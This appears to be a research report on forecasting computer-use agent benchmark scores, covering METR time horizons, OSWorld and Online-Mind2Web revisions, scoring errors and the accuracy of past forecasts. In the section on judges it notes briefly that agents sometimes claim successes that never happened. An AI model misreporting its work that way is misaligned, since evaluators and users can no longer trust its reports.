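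A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about 21 to 27 months behind, which agrees with METR's own estimate of roughly two years.

METR had much less data here than for its own tasks. Estimating both $h$ and $\beta$ requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of easier and harder ones. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed $\beta$ was 0.6, as on its software tasks, and searched for the horizon $h$ that would produce that score. It estimated human times on OSWorld by dividing the lengths of demonstrations by 0.7236, the human success rate.

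Tests of this shortcut gave mixed results. On METR's own tasks, its horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true $\beta$ was much higher than 0.6, and the shortcut overestimated how fast horizons were growing. On a benchmark of questions about videos, length barely affected success, so a horizon would have meant little.

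METR reports high uncertainty for computer use. It listed task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena first among possible experiments, because they would show whether longer tasks are harder for the agents.

### A worked projection

Epoch AI gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for OSWorld's tasks and a score of a little over 40% for the best systems of spring 2025. As a simplification, treat every task as exactly 112 seconds long and the score as exactly 40%. The log-odds of 40% are −0.405, so with $\beta = 0.6$

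$$\log_2 h = \log_2 112 - \frac{0.405}{0.6}, \qquad h \approx 70 \text{ seconds}$$

With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles three times in a year and reaches about 560 seconds. The formula then gives a score of 80%. With a doubling time of seven months it doubles only 1.7 times, reaches about 230 seconds, and gives 65%. Both doubling times were in use in 2025, and Kwa and colleagues had published evidence for both. The choice between them moves the forecast by 15 points after a year. It also moves the date at which agents reach 90% by 13 months, from about 17 months away to about 30. (Epoch AI itself expected over 85% by the end of 2025, which would have needed a doubling time of under three months.)

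The forecast is just as sensitive to $\beta$:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Horizon at the start | Score after a year, 4-month doubling | Score after a year, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 seconds | 62% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 70 seconds | 80% | 65% |
| 1.0 | 85 seconds | 93% | 79% |

The same starting score therefore supports anything from 53% to 93%, and nothing in the table is an extreme assumption.

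Estimating the doubling time from the benchmark itself removes some of this uncertainty. The two OSWorld scores from 2024 and 2025 imply that the log-odds grow by about 1.67 a year. The doubling time is then 4.3 months if $\beta = 0.6$ and 2.2 months if $\beta = 0.3$, but both give the same forecast because the score depends only on the ratio $\beta/d$. A wrong $\beta$ distorts the forecast when the doubling time is taken from another domain, such as software.

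The assumed task length matters less, because the projected score depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. METR's correction for human failures raises the task length from 112 to 155 seconds and the horizon from 70 to 97 seconds, which leaves the score unchanged. Treating all the tasks as equally long distorts the projection more. In a real benchmark, models solve the short tasks first and the long ones later, so the score rises more gradually than this calculation implies.

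The same arithmetic can add a timescale to Fang and colleagues' lower-bound claim. Starting from their 36%, the formula with $\beta = 0.6$ gives 61% after a year with the slower doubling time and 77% with the faster one. Starting from the ends of the confidence interval, 20% and 55%, widens the range to 41–88%. These projections assume that voice agents improve as computer-use agents do. This is doubtful where mishearing is the main cause of failure, because the chance of mishearing a password has no obvious connection with how long the task takes a person.

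### What later results suggest about the slope

METR notes that two benchmarks from the same domain allow a rough estimate of $\beta$, but cautions that their tasks may differ in more than length. *OSWorld 2.0* now makes this estimate possible for computer use. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and it reports that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds on 20.6% of its tasks and 83.5% of those in the older OSWorld-Verified. If every task had the median length for its benchmark, the log-odds of success would fall by 2.97 over about 5.7 doublings of task length, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.52 and a horizon of about 16 minutes.

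That is close to the 0.6 that METR had to assume, though the match is partly luck. The newer tasks are also harder in ways unrelated to length, such as messages that arrive halfway through and change what the agent has to do.

Agents also did worse on longer tasks within *OSWorld 2.0*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any task longer than that. If the shorter group averaged 30 minutes, a $\beta$ of 0.6 would predict a drop from 22% to about 7% at 150 minutes. Length therefore predicts difficulty on average, but often not for individual tasks, and many tasks that people find easy remain hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that forecasts based on horizons transfer only partially.

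### Estimating the difficulty of each task

If human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, an alternative is to infer difficulty from the agents' own results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ completes task $i$ is

$$P = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The difficulties come entirely from the pattern of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models complete gets a high $b$, however long it takes a person.

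Liu and colleagues compared these difficulties with the human times for METR's tasks. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale ($R^2 = 0.81$), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This let them estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months, close to the figure from Kwa and colleagues.

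If every model fails a task, the results show that the task is too hard for them but not by how much. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks on Cybench, although these tasks matter most for forecasting later models.

None of their benchmarks tests agents that operate software through a screen, and their conversion from difficulty to human time probably wouldn't carry over to those agents' tasks. METR's comparison implies that a two-minute desktop task was about as hard for the agents of 2025 as a software task of 80 to 200 minutes, so a conversion based on software tasks would estimate that the desktop task takes a person hours. A forecaster could still estimate task difficulties from OSWorld results and use them to project a score without converting to human time.

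Other researchers try to predict difficulty before any agent has attempted the task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a much weaker correlation between difficulty and human time, 0.42. For graphical interfaces, Liu and colleagues describe TaskSense, which breaks a task into the mental steps a person takes before each action and adds up their difficulty. Its estimates match human completion times well, but they may not match difficulty for an AI agent, which may struggle to read a cluttered screen but easily remember a long list.

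Other methods skip the difficult tasks altogether. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast computer-use agents work, mentions PACE, which predicts agents' scores from cheap tests in which the model doesn't act as an agent. Such a method could save a lot of money, but it would face the same problem as the chat ratings if the cheap tests don't involve the skills that hold the agents back.

### Scaffolds and extra computing power

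Every forecast continues some assumption about elicitation, often without stating it.

| Forecast | Scaffold | Computing power during the task |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve on leaderboard scores | Keeps improving at the past rate | Keeps growing at the past rate |
| Pimpale and colleagues, low elicitation | One simple scaffold for all models | Capped at 50 messages or 2 million tokens |
| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | Includes the best public scaffolds | Whatever the leaderboard entries used |
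| Ho and colleagues | Consistent in Epoch AI's own tests, mixed in others | No separate term |
| METR, software tasks | Chosen for each model on a small set of practice tasks | Enough that more would add little |
| METR, OSWorld | Whatever the leaderboard entries used | Whatever the leaderboard entries used |
| Liu and colleagues | A default scaffold in their own runs, mixed in leaderboard data | Up to 1,000 turns in most of their own runs |

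A fixed scaffold isolates progress in the models but will underestimate what people achieve with better tools. Mixed scaffolds come closer to the real frontier, but the trend could slow when the easy improvements to scaffolds run out. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats the model and the scaffold as separate inputs when predicting whether a coding agent will complete a task, so a forecaster could in principle improve one and hold the other constant.

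Forecasts also need to separate gains from more computing power from gains from better models. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored about 13% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and cost about $25 per task at the highest limit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6%, but it wrote six times as much output and cost about $72 per task. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spending more. But a forecaster who projects the higher score also assumes that someone will pay for it, and none of these methods includes a price.

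## Are scores from different dates comparable?

All of these forecasting methods treat a change in score between two dates as a change in the agents, which is right only if the test stayed the same. Suppose an agent can complete 40 of 100 tasks. Over the next year, website redesigns break 10 of those 40, and the same agent scores 30%. The benchmark's maintainers then repair the 10 tasks and five others that had never worked, and the agent scores 45%. A trend line through these scores would show a decline followed by rapid progress, although the agent never changed.

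Both kinds of change can affect tests that use real software and live websites. OSWorld, the source of most of the scores in the calculations so far, has changed several times since its release. Online-Mind2Web, a test of browser agents on live websites, has also changed several times.

### What OSWorld contains

Eight of the 369 tasks that Xie and colleagues wrote need a Google Drive account, and most evaluators leave them out. An agent that completes 80% of the other 361 tasks would score 78.3% on the full set if it failed all eight.

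Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark task by task. One author classified every task, the other gave a second opinion on a random sample, and most of the percentages reflect how often both agreed. All the tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, and mostly use free software such as the office suite LibreOffice. The median task takes at least six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only about 5% take more than 50. About 8% are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to recognise this.

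Almost half of the tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface. About 15% need only a terminal, and in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but a model can write a few lines of code, and the scoring script accepts the result.

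A score may rise because agents have become better at programming. Suppose 45% of a benchmark's tasks can be done largely with code, and an agent completes 30% of those and 30% of the rest. If its successor completes 90% of the first group but still 30% of the second, the score rises from 30% to 57% without any improvement at clicking. This matters for forecasts about browser agents, because an agent filling in a bank's transfer form has no terminal in which to run code.

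About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which Epoch AI considers a normal rate for an AI benchmark. In one, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong. Many others are ambiguous, so scores partly measure how well a model guesses what the task's author meant. For example, the two reviewers disagreed about whether an instruction to align a text box on a slide was clear enough to follow.

### The July 2025 revision

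XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, users still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people then worked for roughly two months to fix them and released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

To keep scores as continuous as possible, the team mostly changed the scoring scripts rather than the tasks. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the new script accepts the answer whether or not the agent also changes the empty line between them. Other repairs changed the starting conditions. In a task about inserting a screenshot at the cursor, the set-up software that positions the cursor could run before LibreOffice had finished loading, so the agent began in the wrong place. The team also replaced a ticket website that blocked automated visitors.

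Most of these repairs should raise scores, because they turn undeserved failures into passes. A few could lower them. For example, some instructions now require the agent to use only a program's built-in features, which rules out workarounds that might have passed before.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly scored 28% on the old version of OSWorld and 35.8% on the new one, which is sometimes cited as evidence that the revision made the benchmark easier. XLANG Lab's announcement doesn't list a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gives a range of 35–44% for advanced general-purpose models on the new version, which fits the second figure. A rise from 28% to 35.8% adds about 0.36 to the log-odds. At the growth rate of 1.67 a year estimated from OSWorld's early scores, that equals about two and a half months of progress, even though the model didn't change.

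However, the score of OpenAI's browser agent Operator reportedly fell from 38% to about 31%, equivalent to losing about two months of progress. The lower step limit (100, down from 200 in the old test) probably doesn't explain the drop, because raising Operator's limit from 50 to 100 on the new version reportedly added only 0.1 points. The scaffold is a more likely reason, since the original scaffolds for Claude and Operator weren't public and XLANG Lab wrote its own. Both comparisons therefore changed the tasks, scoring and scaffold at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the revision. No single correction would convert old scores into new ones.

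The growth rate of 1.67 was calculated from two scores that predate the revision, so the revision doesn't affect it. But a 2026 score comes from the new version, so using it to check the projection means comparing results from different versions.

The maintainers also kept changing the benchmark after July 2025, and had edited about another 10% of the task instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. People still call every version "OSWorld", so readers often can't tell which tasks a published score covers. About 10% of tasks also depend on live data from the internet. One asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend, and its scoring script looks for items at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. The reported record can also change depending on which result is counted. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld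 score of 2025 as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%.

Epoch AI concludes that much of the rise in OSWorld scores reflects real improvement in computer use. That seems right, since the best agents rose from below 10% to almost 70%, and revising the test changed the scores of Claude and Operator by far less than that. Changes to the test matter more when a forecast depends on a difference of five or ten points.

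### "An Illusion of Progress?"

By early 2025, developers of several browser agents had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the benchmark was too easy. To test this, they built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

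Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Many of the tasks come from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark that used saved copies of web pages. When they checked 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. They kept or rewrote some of the working tasks, adapted others from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent completed only 22% of the tasks they tried it on.

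Xue and colleagues ran six agents, started each task on a specified website and told the agents not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Online-Mind2Web had harder tasks, a ban on search shortcuts and stricter judging, and each could have contributed to Operator's fall from nearly 90% to 61%. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) standardises how evaluators set up and judge WebVoyager's tasks. Operator completed 68.6% of them, with results from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. Most of the fall therefore occurred without Online-Mind2Web's harder tasks, which suggests that generous test conditions raised the early scores more than easy tasks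 did, although the websites had also changed in the meantime.

The paper also reports that three newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. According to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that collects published scores, SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all used GPT-4o in this test. Comparing them shows that a year of work on scaffolds had added little for that model, but it doesn't show that models had stopped improving. The two agents with newer models scored almost twice as high.

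### What later agents scored on the live-site benchmark

| Model and set-up | Success rate on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, SeeAct scaffold | 42.3% |
| GPT-5, numbered labels on the page's buttons and fields | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots and click coordinates | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4, a specialised interface | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own test from screenshots | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5, set-up not specified | 74.7% |

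The lower GPT-5 score comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The higher GPT-5 score and the GPT-5.5 score come from published results collected in *HyWe* (2026). For GPT-5.4, *CUAWright* (2026) reports 77.5% with its own interface and quotes 33.5% from another group's test with ordinary screenshots, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8%.

Results for GPT-5.4 alone differ by 59 points, so the apparent trend across models depends on which scores are compared. The highest published score for each model suggests that browser agents made a very large improvement and then got worse with GPT-5.5, while comparing GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5.4 using ordinary screenshots suggests that they had already declined by GPT-5.4. Neither conclusion is justified.

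The task list also changed, but not enough to explain such a gap. The benchmark's dataset page, *Online Mind2Web*, records that its maintainers replaced 36 of the 300 tasks in November 2025 because they no longer worked or ran into tests that block automated visitors. Replacing 12% of the tasks can change a score by at most 12 points. Losing 36 tasks in about seven months is a rate of roughly 20% a year. The original Mind2Web lost a little over a quarter of its tasks a year, if all of them worked in 2023.

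The choice of judge can also change an agent's score substantially. Because human judges are expensive, Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, which uses a language model to list a task's requirements, pick out the relevant screenshots and decide whether the agent met every requirement. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts. For the same set of attempts by Operator, people counted 61.3% as successes, o4-mini 58.3% and GPT-4o 71.8%.

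Differences between judges can even reverse the order of two models. Steel.dev lists results from Yutori, which makes a browser agent. Human judges gave Claude 4.0 a score of 61.0% and Claude 4.5 a score of 55.0%, while WebJudge gave them 47.7% and 59.3%. The highest score on Steel.dev's list, 97.0%, comes from the company Browser Use, which tested its own agent with its own judge.

OSU NLP, the research group that maintains the benchmark, has rules to prevent some of this. Agents must start on the specified website, and automatic scoring must use o4-mini as the judge. The judge's input may include the agent's actions but not its claims about what it did, because agents sometimes report successes that never happened. The group also keeps human and automatic scores on separate leaderboards.

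### Wrong verdicts

OSWorld scores attempts with scripts instead of a language model, but scripts make mistakes too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and the rest from four benchmarks of web tasks. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those where the models disagreed.

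Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had completed the task but the scoring script rejected its answer. The other 4.7% were broken tasks that no agent could have completed, such as an OSWorld task that asks for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data (the two figures don't sum to exactly 15.3% because of rounding). The reviewers often found these cases hard to judge. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, one language model counted 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups counted 20.2%.

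For OSWorld-Verified alone, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong, so the 2025 revision had not removed the problem. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. *VeriCUA* (2026) provides some independent support. Its automatic checker accepted 28 OSWorld attempts that the official script had marked as failures, and the script was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

Suppose an agent has a reported score of 80%, and 15.3% of its failures should not have counted as failures. Counting them as successes adds $0.20 \times 0.153$, or about 3 points, for a score of 83%. Removing the broken tasks from the total instead also gives 83%. The same error rate changes a weak agent's score much more, because it has more failures to correct. A reported score of 20% would become 32% if the wrong failures were counted as successes.

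The error rate probably differs between agents, though. If 7% of tasks are always wrongly marked as failures, they make up 17.5% of the failures of an agent that scores 60% but 35% of the failures of one that scores 80%. The second agent's corrected score would be 87% instead of 83%.

False passes push the other way, and Dong and colleagues didn't look for them. Epoch AI found scoring scripts that were too lenient, such as one for a task about zooming out of a spreadsheet that would accept a zoom level too small to read. If $s$ is the reported score, $w$ the share of failures that are wrong and $v$ the share of passes that are wrong, then

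$$\text{corrected score} = s(1 - v) + (1 - s)w$$

At a reported score of 80%, the two kinds of error cancel out if 3.8% of passes are false. The real share may be higher. Xue and colleagues cite results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 attempts at web tasks. People confirmed 83.8% of the successes recorded by rule-based scripts, so about 16% of those passes were false.

| Reported score | Corrected for false failures only | Corrected for both |
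|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 29% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 80% | 83% | 70% |

With both corrections, a reported rise from 20% to 80% becomes a rise from 29% to 70%, or 41 points instead of 60. Scoring errors can therefore exaggerate progress even when the error rates stay constant. These figures are only illustrative, because the false-pass rate comes from web benchmarks and OSWorld's may be quite different.

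A language model used as a judge can also err in either direction. *StructAgent* (2026) compared a judge similar to WebJudge with human verdicts on 150 attempts and found 7 false passes and 14 false failures. The judge was wrong about one attempt in seven, but the overall success rate was only 4.7 points too low because some of the errors cancelled out.

### What a usable series needs

Scores from different dates are comparable only if the tasks, and everything else that affects whether an agent can complete them, stay the same. Dong and colleagues recommend fixing and publishing the versions of the operating system, applications and scaffold, and giving the tasks, environment and scoring scripts one version number together. Researchers can't stop the live web from changing. They can build copies of websites, as WebArena's developers did, but copies cover far fewer sites and don't change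 as real ones do.

When the test has to change, the alternative is to re-run old agents on the new version. Suppose an agent scored 40% in 2025 and a new one scores 70% in 2026. If the old agent scores 48% on the 2026 version, then 22 points of the 30-point gain are the new agent's lead on the same test, and the other 8 came from the change in the test. In log-odds, the growth falls from 1.25 to 0.93 a year. One old agent isn't enough, as the opposite results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator show. Companies also withdraw old models, so the best candidates are open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

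The scaffold used for each score also needs to be published. XLANG Lab runs agents itself before it lists them as verified, and releases the code and the recorded attempts, so other researchers can see what changed between two entries. Scores from one fixed scaffold and scores from the best available scaffolds belong in separate series.

Evaluators need to run each agent several times. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0. The deviation is zero because the model had only one run, so it isn't evidence that the score is stable. If the model had an independent 86% chance of success on each of 361 tasks, its score would typically vary by about 1.8 points between runs. The scores of two such agents would have to differ by about 5 points with one run each, or a little over 2 points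 with five runs each, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real variation is probably smaller, because agents always pass some tasks and always fail others.

The Princeton leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* lists only one run for each agent, and its top five scores, from 39.0% to 42.3%, are so close that another run could reorder them. Its maintainers have also stopped adding new models, so it won't include agents such as GPT-5.4. OSWorld-Verified, with central testing and published code, comes closer to providing a series of scores that can be compared over time, but its instructions have kept changing and some of its top scores come from a single run.

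## How accurate were forecasts of computer-use scores?

OSWorld has changed since 2024, but it is still the easiest benchmark for checking forecasts of computer use, because several groups publicly predicted its scores for specific dates. Most of them predicted what the best score would be at the end of 2025.

The OSWorld question comes from a survey that Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran for AI Digest from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and describe in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Respondents could see the best score so far, 24.5%, and the human score, 72.4%. Of the 421 respondents, 352 answered this question. Their median forecast was 60%, so the typical respondent expected agents to close about three-quarters of the gap to humans in a year.

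Two prediction websites, Metaculus and Manifold, copied the question under the title *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* Metaculus (2024) combined its users' forecasts, though only 11 users had answered by June 2025. Manifold let people bet on seven ranges of scores.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might become superhuman by 2027. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. A footnote, quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), predicts a score of 65% on OSWorld for mid-2025. The scenario reportedly also has a fictional company's model reaching 80% in private in December 2025 and being released publicly in April 2026.

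| Forecast | Made | Best score then | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binksmith and colleagues, survey median | Nov 2024 – Jan 2025 | 24.5% | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Manifold, implied median | Feb 2025 | 38% | About 74% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| *AI 2027*, first figure | Apr 2025 | 38% (Operator) | 65% by mid-2025 | 60.8% in August, 69.9% in October |
| *AI 2027*, second figure | Apr 2025 | 38% (Operator) | 80% in private by Dec 2025, in public by Apr 2026 | 80.4% in public in Apr 2026 |
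| Epoch AI | Spring 2025 | A little over 40% | Over 85% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Metaculus, median | June 2025 | About 45% | 72.3% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Informal projection from step counts | Mid-2025 | 45% | About 80% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |

The forecasters had the original OSWorld in mind, while the outcomes come from OSWorld-Verified.

The survey's median forecast was almost 13 points too low, and agents passed 60% in early August 2025, nearly five months earlier than forecast. The median was still far more accurate than assuming no change, which would have been 48 points too low. Forecasts made from February 2025 onwards were close or too high. Those forecasters had a large advantage because OpenAI had released Operator, which scored 38%, in late January.

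A simple S-curve might have forecast scores as well as the survey did. Fitted to the 12.24% score from April 2024 and the 24.5% score that respondents saw, it gives about 58% for the end of 2025 if agents reached 24.5% just as the survey opened, and about 76% if they reached it two months earlier. With so few past scores, uncertainty about the date of one score affects the forecast more than the choice between a formula and a person's judgement.

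The informal projection extrapolated the number of actions that agents could manage. Agents completed 45% of tasks in mid-2025, and 45% of a sample of 73 tasks needed no more than about 27 actions, suggesting that agents could manage about that many. If this limit doubled every three months, it would pass 100 actions by the end of the year, enough for about 80% of the sample. A second estimate assumed that agents' time horizon doubled every four months and gave more than 80%.

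The step-count method assumes that agents complete every task up to some length and none beyond it. Its predictions also depend heavily on how one counts actions. By Epoch AI's count, only about 5% of OSWorld tasks take more than 50 actions, so the same reasoning would have predicted a score above 95%.

### Which result counts?

Three figures could serve as the best OSWorld score of 2025. Epoch AI's original figure of 66.3% matches the result Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The corrected figure of 72.6% matches an 11 December entry in Yutori's copy of the official results. That entry is for Agent S3, a scaffold from Simular that combined Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 and chose among ten attempts at each task. Steel.dev, which collects developers' own results, lists a third figure, 76.3% from October, for an agent that its developer had trained on OSWorld's virtual machines.

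The survey median was 6, 13 or 16 points too low, depending on whether the best result is taken to be 66.3%, 72.6% or 76.3%. The rules allowed scaffolds, so 66.3% can't be the best result. They also called for adjusting or disqualifying scores that training on the test had substantially inflated, which is a reason to be wary of 76.3%. The most defensible outcome is therefore 72.6%.

Deciding which systems were eligible took some interpretation. The rules capped a system's computing costs at what a person would earn for doing the same task equally well. At $30 an hour, the cap for a two-minute task would be $1. The rules also excluded systems that made several attempts and let the benchmark's scoring script pick the best one. A trader on Manifold argued that Agent S3 was eligible because it chose between its attempts without seeing the official scores.

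Traders also disagreed about whether OSWorld-Verified counted. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, initially wanted to use the original benchmark or an estimated score on it, and considered cancelling the question if neither was possible. The official leaderboard showed only models without extra tools by default, so at least one trader missed the higher scores. In the last odds before Manifold settled the market in January 2026, traders gave 83% to the correct range, 70–80%, and 7% to the range below it. The 72.6% score had been on record for weeks by then, so the remaining doubt was mostly about the rules.

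A late result also determined which range the market settled on. The best verified score before 11 December was 69.9%. If Simular had submitted its new result three weeks later, the market would have settled on 60–70%, even though agents would have been just as capable.

### Were forecasters confident to the right degree?

Respondents could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Of the 127 valid intervals Epoch AI counted for OSWorld, 109 (85.8%) contained the true value, which suggests that respondents were slightly too cautious.

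Epoch AI doesn't specify whether it used 66.3% or 72.6% as the true value. Its appendix still gives 66.3% for OSWorld, so the older figure seems more likely. Using 72.6% instead would turn any interval that ended between the two figures into a miss and any that began between them into a hit. Because the median forecast was 60%, more intervals probably ended in that range than began in it. The newer figure would then lower the 85.8% hit rate, perhaps to about 80% or less.

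One question can't show much about calibration in any case, since all 127 intervals depend on a single outcome. If agents had scored 95%, most of the intervals would probably have missed together. The survey's other questions help a little. Respondents gave valid intervals for seven questions, including five about benchmarks:

| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|
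| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 57.7% |

Across the benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is almost exactly the right share. The group's uncertainty about benchmarks was therefore realistic, although five outcomes in one year is a small sample. Only about a third of those who answered the OSWorld question gave a valid interval, and they may have thought harder than the rest.

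The errors were also similar in size to those of formulas based on release dates. For the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, 13 too low on OSWorld, 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 too low on FrontierMath. The root-mean-square error was about 12 points, near the top of the 8 to 12.5 points that Pimpale and colleagues found for such formulas, though they used different benchmarks and often shorter periods.

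AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they weren't typical of AI researchers or the public. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated progress on OSWorld. Across the survey's AI research benchmarks, those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been "somewhat too bullish" about benchmark scores in general.

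### AI 2027's two figures

*Checking in on AI-2027* takes "mid-2025" to mean August and compares the predicted 65% with the roughly 62% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at the end of September. It concludes that progress was weeks behind the scenario. One commenter objected that the prediction was about the original OSWorld, not the revised version, and that the best score on the original might have been only about 56%. This estimate assumed that the revision had raised every agent's score as it had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The commenter partly withdrew the objection after learning that Operator had scored lower on the revised version.

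The scenario looks slightly more accurate when judged by the official results. CoAct-1 had already reached 60.8% on 4 August, and Agent S3 passed 65% on about 4 October. *AI 2027* appeared on 3 April, so agents took about six months to make the progress it had expected in five, which is about 80% of the predicted pace.

The 80% prediction was more accurate. H Company's Holo3 scored 80.4% on 20 April 2026, the month the scenario gave for such a model's public release. But Holo3 is specialised for operating computers, whereas the scenario's model is a general one that is especially good at AI research. If only general models count, the milestone came about a month later than predicted, when Anthropic reported 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. The part of the prediction about unreleased models is hard to check because companies rarely publish those models' scores.

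*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, estimates that progress on measurable predictions ran at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. That figure is an average across categories, including revenue, computing power and AI's effect on research speed. The mean across individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The post discusses coding benchmarks but not OSWorld, so the 65% doesn't measure the accuracy of the computer-use forecast. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Its computer-use forecast was therefore more accurate than its coding forecast, although coding is central to the scenario.

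### Engineering or eyesight?

According to Epoch AI, among the survey respondents who explained their forecasts, those who expected high scores tended to see OSWorld's tasks as "engineering problems" that researchers could solve with more time and effort. Those who expected low scores thought the tasks required skill with images as well as text, which language models tended to lack.

Xie and colleagues had found that misplaced clicks caused most early failures, which gave pessimistic forecasters good evidence for their view. These forecasters assumed that agents would have to click more accurately to score well, but agents can do almost half of the tasks largely without the graphical interface. Epoch AI thinks few people knew this when they made their forecasts.

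If an agent completes every task that doesn't depend on the interface, about 45% of the total, it needs to complete only roughly half of the remaining tasks to reach 72.6% overall. Agents could therefore have produced the 2025 outcome while still being quite bad at using a screen.

The 2026 scores are harder to explain this way. By August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% in the leaderboard category for models with no separate channel for running code and no text listing of what is on the screen. The best score in that category in July 2025 was 43.9%. Even if Claude Fable 5 completed every task in the easier 45%, it must also have completed about three-quarters of the rest. Agents thus got around the weakness at first and later largely overcame it, at least on short tasks.

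The optimists had the better argument, and developers' later work fits it. H Company trained Holo3 specifically to operate computers. Judging by its name, Holo3 has 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion and scored only about six points higher. Focused effort can evidently make up for a model's much smaller size. But focusing on one kind of test may raise the score by more than it improves computer use in general, and the optimists' argument doesn't distinguish between the two.

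### Scores since the end of 2025

Yutori's copy of the official results gives this series for OSWorld-Verified:

| Up to | Best system of any kind | Best model without extra channels |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| End of October 2025 | 69.9% | 62.9% |
| End of December 2025 | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| End of March 2026 | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| End of April 2026 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| End of June 2026 | 83.6% | 80.4% |
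| 7 August 2026 | 90.2% | 86.0% |

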